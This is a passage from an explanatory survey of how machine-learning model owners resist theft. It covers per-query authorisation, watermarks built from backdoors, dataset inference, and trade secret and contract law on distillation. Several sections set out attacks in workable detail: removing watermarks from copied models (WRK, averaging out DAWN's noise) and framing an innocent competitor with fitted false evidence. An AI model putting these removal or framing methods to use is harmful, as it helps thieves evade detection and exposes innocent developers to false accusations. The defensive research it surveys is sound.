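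Obfuscation alone can't enforce a limit on the number of queries. The program has to record how many it has answered, and the user controls the computer that stores the record. If the limit is 1,000, the user can save a copy of everything before the first query and restore it after the thousandth, even if obfuscation hides the counter. To enforce the limit, the owner needs either hardware that the user can't reset, such as a TEE with a protected counter, or some way to authorise each query.

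Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, studied per-query authorisation. The user keeps the model but asks the owner for permission each time:

1. *Request permission.* The user's device calculates a short code from the input, such as a cryptographic hash, and sends it to the owner. The owner doesn't need to see the input itself.

2. *Issue a token.* If the owner approves, it uses a secret key to create a token that is valid only for that input.

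3. *Run the model.* The program gives a good answer if the token is valid, and a poor one or none if it isn't.

Putting a check in front of an ordinary model doesn't protect it, because a user who can edit the program can delete the check and keep the model. The check has to be so entangled with the model's calculations that nobody can remove it without ruining the model.

Cheng and colleagues state that indistinguishability obfuscation would make this possible if users can't forge tokens. However, the basic definition doesn't seem to be enough. Two protected programs that contain different models aren't equivalent, because they give different answers when they receive valid tokens, so the definition doesn't require the obfuscator to hide which model is inside. A full proof would probably need tokens with properties beyond being hard to forge.

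Authorising queries also doesn't stop anyone from learning from the answers. Cheng and colleagues prove that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries. They also calculate a number of random queries that is always enough to build a good surrogate:

*N* ≥ *C*(*d* + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

Here *d* measures the complexity of the family of models, ε is the surrogate's permitted average squared error, δ is the chance of failure, and *C* is a constant. Halving ε multiplies the number by four.

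Authorising slightly fewer queries than this does not guarantee that the model is safe, because the formula gives a number that is sufficient for theft, not necessarily the minimum. A thief who already has suitable pictures may need far fewer, as Jagielski and colleagues did. The formula also ignores computing time, so finding the surrogate could be impractical even with enough answers.

With per-query authorisation, the user's inputs stay private and the owner can charge for each answer, but the device has to contact the owner for every query. OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, uses fingerprints hidden in the model instead of cryptographic obfuscation. The fingerprints let the owner detect unauthorised use afterwards, and financial penalties are meant to discourage it.

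## Proving that a copy was made: watermarks, fingerprints and the law

An owner who can't prevent copying may still be able to prove that a competitor's model is a copy. The usual evidence is behaviour that an independently built model would be very unlikely to share. A watermark is behaviour that the owner trains into the model for this purpose, while a fingerprint is a quirk that the model already has.

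### A secret list of odd answers

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, made a watermark from a backdoor, which is behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. They picked 100 abstract pictures, assigned each a random label such as "automobile", and trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on them along with its ordinary images. The marked model gave the assigned label for all 100 pictures, while an unmarked model did so for seven. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

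To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the secret pictures and counts the matches. Suppose there are ten pictures and ten classes. An independent model has a one-in-ten chance of matching each random label, so the chance that it matches all ten is (1/10)¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A copy may have lost part of the mark, so the owner may have to accept fewer matches. The chance that an independent model matches five or more out of ten is about one in 600. Using more pictures reduces the risk of a false match, since the chance of 40 or more matches out of 100 is about three in 10¹⁵.

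The calculation works for any independent model because only the labels need to be random. Even a model that calls every abstract picture a frog has a one-in-ten-billion chance of matching ten random labels. But the owner must draw each label separately, because that model would match all ten if the owner had labelled every picture "frog".

The owner must also fix the list before seeing the suspect model, or they could write down its answers. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a timestamped cryptographic commitment, which hides the list but prevents the owner from changing it. An owner could still commit to a million different lists and reveal whichever best matched the suspect model, which would raise the chance of a false match on ten pictures to one in 10,000. A judge could guard against this by requiring more pictures or allowing only one commitment per model.

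Once a thief has seen the list of pictures, the owner can't rely on it again, because the thief can retrain the copy to answer those pictures differently. Adi and colleagues suggest keeping several lists, or using a cryptographic protocol that proves the match without revealing the pictures.

They also prove that a thief can't remove the watermark, assuming that stripping out the backdoor can't be done much faster than training a new model. To test this, they trained marked models further in four ways. Marks included from the start survived better than marks added to a finished model.

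### Why a surrogate can lose the mark

Those tests started from the marked model itself. A surrogate trained on the victim's answers may never learn the mark. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, illustrate this with a tiny network. It takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and should answer 1 if they add up to more than 1. As a watermark, it also answers 1 whenever the second input is −1, which never happens in normal use. The network calculates

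ReLU(*x*₁) + 2 ReLU(*x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₂ + 2) + 1

and answers 1 if the result is positive. For ordinary inputs, this simplifies to *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, as it should. For the secret input (1, −1), it gives 1 + 0 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the answer is 1.

A thief who queries only ordinary inputs gets a surrogate that calculates roughly 0.96 ReLU(*x*₁) + 1.08 ReLU(*x*₂) − 1. The surrogate does the task well, but for (1, −1) the result is −0.04, so it answers 0, and the thief has removed the watermark without knowing it existed.

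In larger networks, Jia and colleagues found that marked and ordinary inputs activated different neurons. Their remedy is to make the model use the same neurons for both. The owner might add a small square to pictures of the digit 1 and label them "7". During training, the owner rewards the network for representing these pictures in the same way as real sevens. The reward is a quantity called the soft nearest neighbour loss:

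−(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln(*S*ᵢ / *A*ᵢ)

Here *A*ᵢ measures how close example *i* is to all the other examples in the network's internal representation, and *S*ᵢ measures its closeness only to those in its own group (marked pictures or real sevens). If the groups are far apart, *S*ᵢ and *A*ᵢ are nearly equal and the loss is close to zero. If half of an example's total closeness is to the other group, that example contributes ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. The owner trains the model to make this loss large, so that the two groups overlap.

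The table shows how often surrogates gave the secret label, minus the rate for unmarked models. The thief had the victim's training images but not their labels.

| Victim's task | Ordinary watermark | Entangled watermark | Accuracy the victim lost by entangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3% | 65.7% | 0.1 points |
| Clothing pictures | 9.0% | 58.1% | 0.2 points |
| Clothing pictures, deeper network | 5.7% | 24.6% | 3.3 points |
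| Spoken words | 3.6% | 41.7% | 0.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 18.7% | 0.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.3% | 21.6% | 0.3 points |

Jia and colleagues calculate that an owner can claim ownership with 95% confidence using fewer than 100 queries to a surrogate. At that standard, the owner could wrongly accuse one innocent model in 20, a far higher rate than one in ten billion.

Even the 5% isn't reliable. Entangled pictures all carry the same label, so the argument from random labels doesn't apply. Jia and colleagues instead assume that an unmarked ten-class model gives the secret label at most 10% of the time, and report that the rate was often much lower. But in *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured a rate of 17.53% for unmarked CIFAR-10 models. With 100 queries, a test based on the 10% assumption would wrongly flag such a model as a copy more than half the time.

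### Looking for traces of the training data

Dataset inference requires no mark, so an owner can use it for a model that is already on sale. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, start from the observation that a classifier tends to be more certain about its training examples than about new ones. A surrogate inherits some of this certainty, even if the thief never saw the examples. The test works as follows:

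1. *Choose the examples.* The owner takes equal numbers of private training images and public images that the victim model never saw.

2. *Measure the suspect's certainty.* The owner adds random noise to each image, a step at a time in one direction, until the suspect model changes its label. More steps mean greater certainty. The owner repeats this in 30 random directions.

3. *Turn the distances into a score.* A small network, trained beforehand on the owner's own model, estimates from the 30 distances whether the image was private.

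4. *Compare the two groups.* A statistical test checks whether the private images score differently on average. The result is either "stolen" or "inconclusive".

Combining many images makes a weak signal usable. For a simple linear model with 50,000 training examples, Maini and colleagues calculate that someone judging a single example would be right 52.6% of the time, barely better than a coin flip, while someone judging the whole collection would be right almost every time.

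In most experiments, the owner could reach 99% confidence by revealing fewer than 50 private images. With only ten, the test still worked well for surrogates trained on a CIFAR-10 classifier's labels. Chance would produce so large a difference about once in 10,000 tests. For the equivalent CIFAR-100 surrogates, it would do so about once in ten tests, which is too often to prove copying. Measuring a model's certainty on 100 images can take up to 30,000 queries.

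The owner chooses the false accusation rate in advance, but that rate holds only if an innocent model would treat the private and public photographs alike. If the private photographs are sharper, any good classifier will be more certain about them. A competitor that scraped the same photographs from the internet and trained on them would also look guilty, although it never used the owner's model.

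### Removing a watermark

*How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven watermarking schemes, including those of Adi and Jia. A watermark counted as removed if it fell below the level needed for an accusation and the copy lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy. None of the schemes withstood every attack. No single attack removed all the watermarks, but combinations of attacks did.

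The papers that proposed the schemes hadn't explained how to set the threshold for an accusation of copying, so Lukas and colleagues tested 100 random watermarks on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models. They set each scheme's threshold so that an unmarked model would exceed it by chance 5% of the time. For Adi's scheme, the threshold was 15.04% of labels. This agrees with a simple calculation in which an unmarked model matches an average of 10 labels out of 100, with a standard deviation of 3, and exceeds about 15 in 5% of cases.

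Lukas and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources, including all the training images when they trained surrogates, but some of the attacks are simple. A scheme called DAWN gives wrong labels to a small fraction of each customer's queries, so that a surrogate trained on the answers learns the mistakes. Their attack on it sends several randomly altered versions of each picture and averages the answers, much as a thief can average out the noise in confidence scores.

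Entangled watermarks resisted many of the earlier removal methods, so Xiao and colleagues designed an attack called WRK specifically for them. Most older watermarks add a pattern to an ordinary picture and give it a new label, so the model must have a boundary between the original picture and the marked version. The thief takes a few suitable pictures, alters them strongly enough that the copy misclassifies them, and gives them random labels. Training the copy on these alongside correctly labelled pictures disrupts the boundaries, even if the thief doesn't know the secret pattern. The attack also resets the copy's last layer and pushes its weights away from their old values.

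Using 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, the WRK attack cut the success rate of an entangled watermark by 91.25%, to below the rate for an unmarked model, and the model lost only 0.54 points of accuracy. Xiao and colleagues say WRK pushed every watermark they attacked below the unmarked rate, but in their results MEA-Defender still had a success rate of 7.64%, compared with 0.96% for unmarked models. An owner with 300 marked pictures would expect about 23 matches from the copy and three from an unmarked model, which is still strong evidence of copying.

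The proposed replacement, the class-feature watermark, trains the model to treat examples of many unrelated things as one class, instead of using marked copies of ordinary examples. The owner then checks whether a suspect model still groups these examples together, even if under a different label. Across five image, text and audio tasks, between 64.67% and 88.72% of the watermark examples stayed grouped after a thief had trained a surrogate model and applied the removal attack WRK. (The paper's summary gives the minimum as 70.15%.) For unmarked models, the figure was between 7% and 15%.

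These are among the best published results for a watermark that must survive both copying and removal. But Xiao and colleagues built WRK to exploit a weakness that their own watermark avoids, so its failure against that watermark is little evidence of what an attack designed for it could do. Their test also counts answers on two labels, the original and the one the group has moved to. An owner who chose the second label after seeing the answers would more easily find a group in a model that isn't a copy.

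Researchers can calculate the risk of a false accusation in advance, at least for random labels, but they mostly have to test by experiment whether a watermark survives. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) is a partial exception. Its method guarantees that the watermark stays in place unless the thief changes the weights by more than a certain total distance. A surrogate trained from scratch has completely different weights, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

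### Framing an innocent competitor

All the calculations so far assume an honest owner. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed how a dishonest one can frame a competitor whose model doesn't exist yet:

1. *Train a model* on the same kind of data that competitors are likely to use.

2. *Prepare the evidence.* The accuser chooses pictures and wrong labels, then alters each picture until the accuser's own model gives the wrong label.

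3. *Seal and timestamp the list,* as an honest owner would.

4. *Wait.* When a competitor releases a model, the accuser opens the list and shows that the model makes the same strange mistakes.

This works because models trained on similar data often misclassify the same pictures. The timestamp is genuine, but the one-in-ten-billion calculation no longer applies, because the accuser fitted the pictures to the labels. Liu and colleagues found that 16 published schemes follow a pattern that allows this attack. They tried it on five, including Adi's scheme, entangled watermarks and dataset inference. In realistic settings, the false claims succeeded every time, including against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition image service.

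A judge could demand more matches before accepting a claim, but then more real thieves would escape, since surrogates usually lose part of a watermark. For Adi's scheme, it should work better to have the owner commit to the pictures first and a trusted outsider then draw the labels at random. Nobody could fit the pictures to the labels in advance, so the original calculation would hold again.

Fingerprints need a different remedy because they have no random labels to draw. In one scheme described by Liu and colleagues, the owner trains several surrogates and several independent models, then searches for altered pictures that fool only the surrogates. A dishonest owner can leave out the independent models and keep pictures that would fool them too. *FIT-Print* (2025) demonstrates false claims against three fingerprinting methods of another type, which compare how models behave on test inputs.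 It proposes tying the fingerprint to a target that the owner must specify.

### What the evidence is worth in court

When theft is rare, a test with a 5% false accusation rate can flag more innocent models than stolen ones, just as a query detector can flag more honest customers than thieves. A rate of one in ten billion avoids this problem.

Proving that a model was copied doesn't establish that the copying was illegal. The most obvious legal protection for a model's weights is trade secret law. In the United States, the main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which applies alongside state laws. The European Union has a directive from the same year that member states have written into national law. Both protect information that has commercial value because it is secret, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

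The reasonable steps that trade secret law requires don't have to be perfect. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers, limits staff access and uses confidentiality agreements would probably qualify. A company that ships an unencrypted model file in a phone app, as many do, would find it much harder to show that it took reasonable steps. A watermark doesn't help meet this requirement, because it doesn't keep the model secret.

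Neither law gives the owner a monopoly on the information. A competitor may use the same information if it developed that information independently or worked it out by reverse engineering. A watermark is most useful as evidence against a claim of independent development. The American statute expressly excludes reverse engineering from the "improper means" it forbids. The European directive allows people to observe, study, take apart or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid legal duty not to.

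A customer who pays for predictions and trains a surrogate on them can therefore argue that this is ordinary reverse engineering. The owner's best reply depends on how the customer got access. The American statute counts misrepresentation as an improper means, so the customer's argument would be considerably weaker if they had opened accounts under false names, as Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of doing.

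Compulife, an American software company, offered free life insurance quotes from its secret database on a public website. Competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that this could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote, and in 2024 it upheld a judgment against the competitors. A model's owner could similarly argue that the model's answers are revealing in bulk, even if each one is harmless alone. The comparison is imperfect, because Compulife's competitors copied part of the database itself, while a surrogate only imitates the original model's behaviour and has different weights.

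Contract terms can fill some of the gaps. A service can forbid customers to train competing models on its answers, and it can sue for breach of contract even if the information isn't secret. In Europe, a valid contract term can also prohibit reverse engineering that would otherwise be lawful. In the United States, it is less clear that breaking such a term makes reverse engineering an improper means, because the statute refers to a duty to maintain secrecy. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, so if a customer breaks the terms and passes the answers to another company, the owner usually can't sue that company for breach of contract. Trade secret law can still apply if the company knew, or should have known, where the information came from.

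For a contract claim, the owner needs to show who sent the queries and what they did with the answers. Account records can help identify the sender, and a watermark can help show how the answers were used. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on American policy, describes the difficulty of proving use as a weakness of existing law, because owners struggle to link their models' outputs to a rival's abilities. It adds that American prosecutors have difficulty reaching people abroad who break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

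Cheng and colleagues propose financial penalties, backed by collateral from users, that could settle some cases without a court. But owners could also profit directly from false claims, so the fingerprints used as evidence would have to withstand dishonest owners as well as users.

The US Congress has been considering bills aimed specifically at distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would use export controls and sanctions against foreign companies that copy American models. 虎嗅网 reported in July 2026 that the House of Representatives had passed it, but it had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to pass it. A second bill, which is bipartisan, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan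 bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Guidance could help companies detect copying, but it wouldn't settle whether customers may legally train a model on answers they have paid for.
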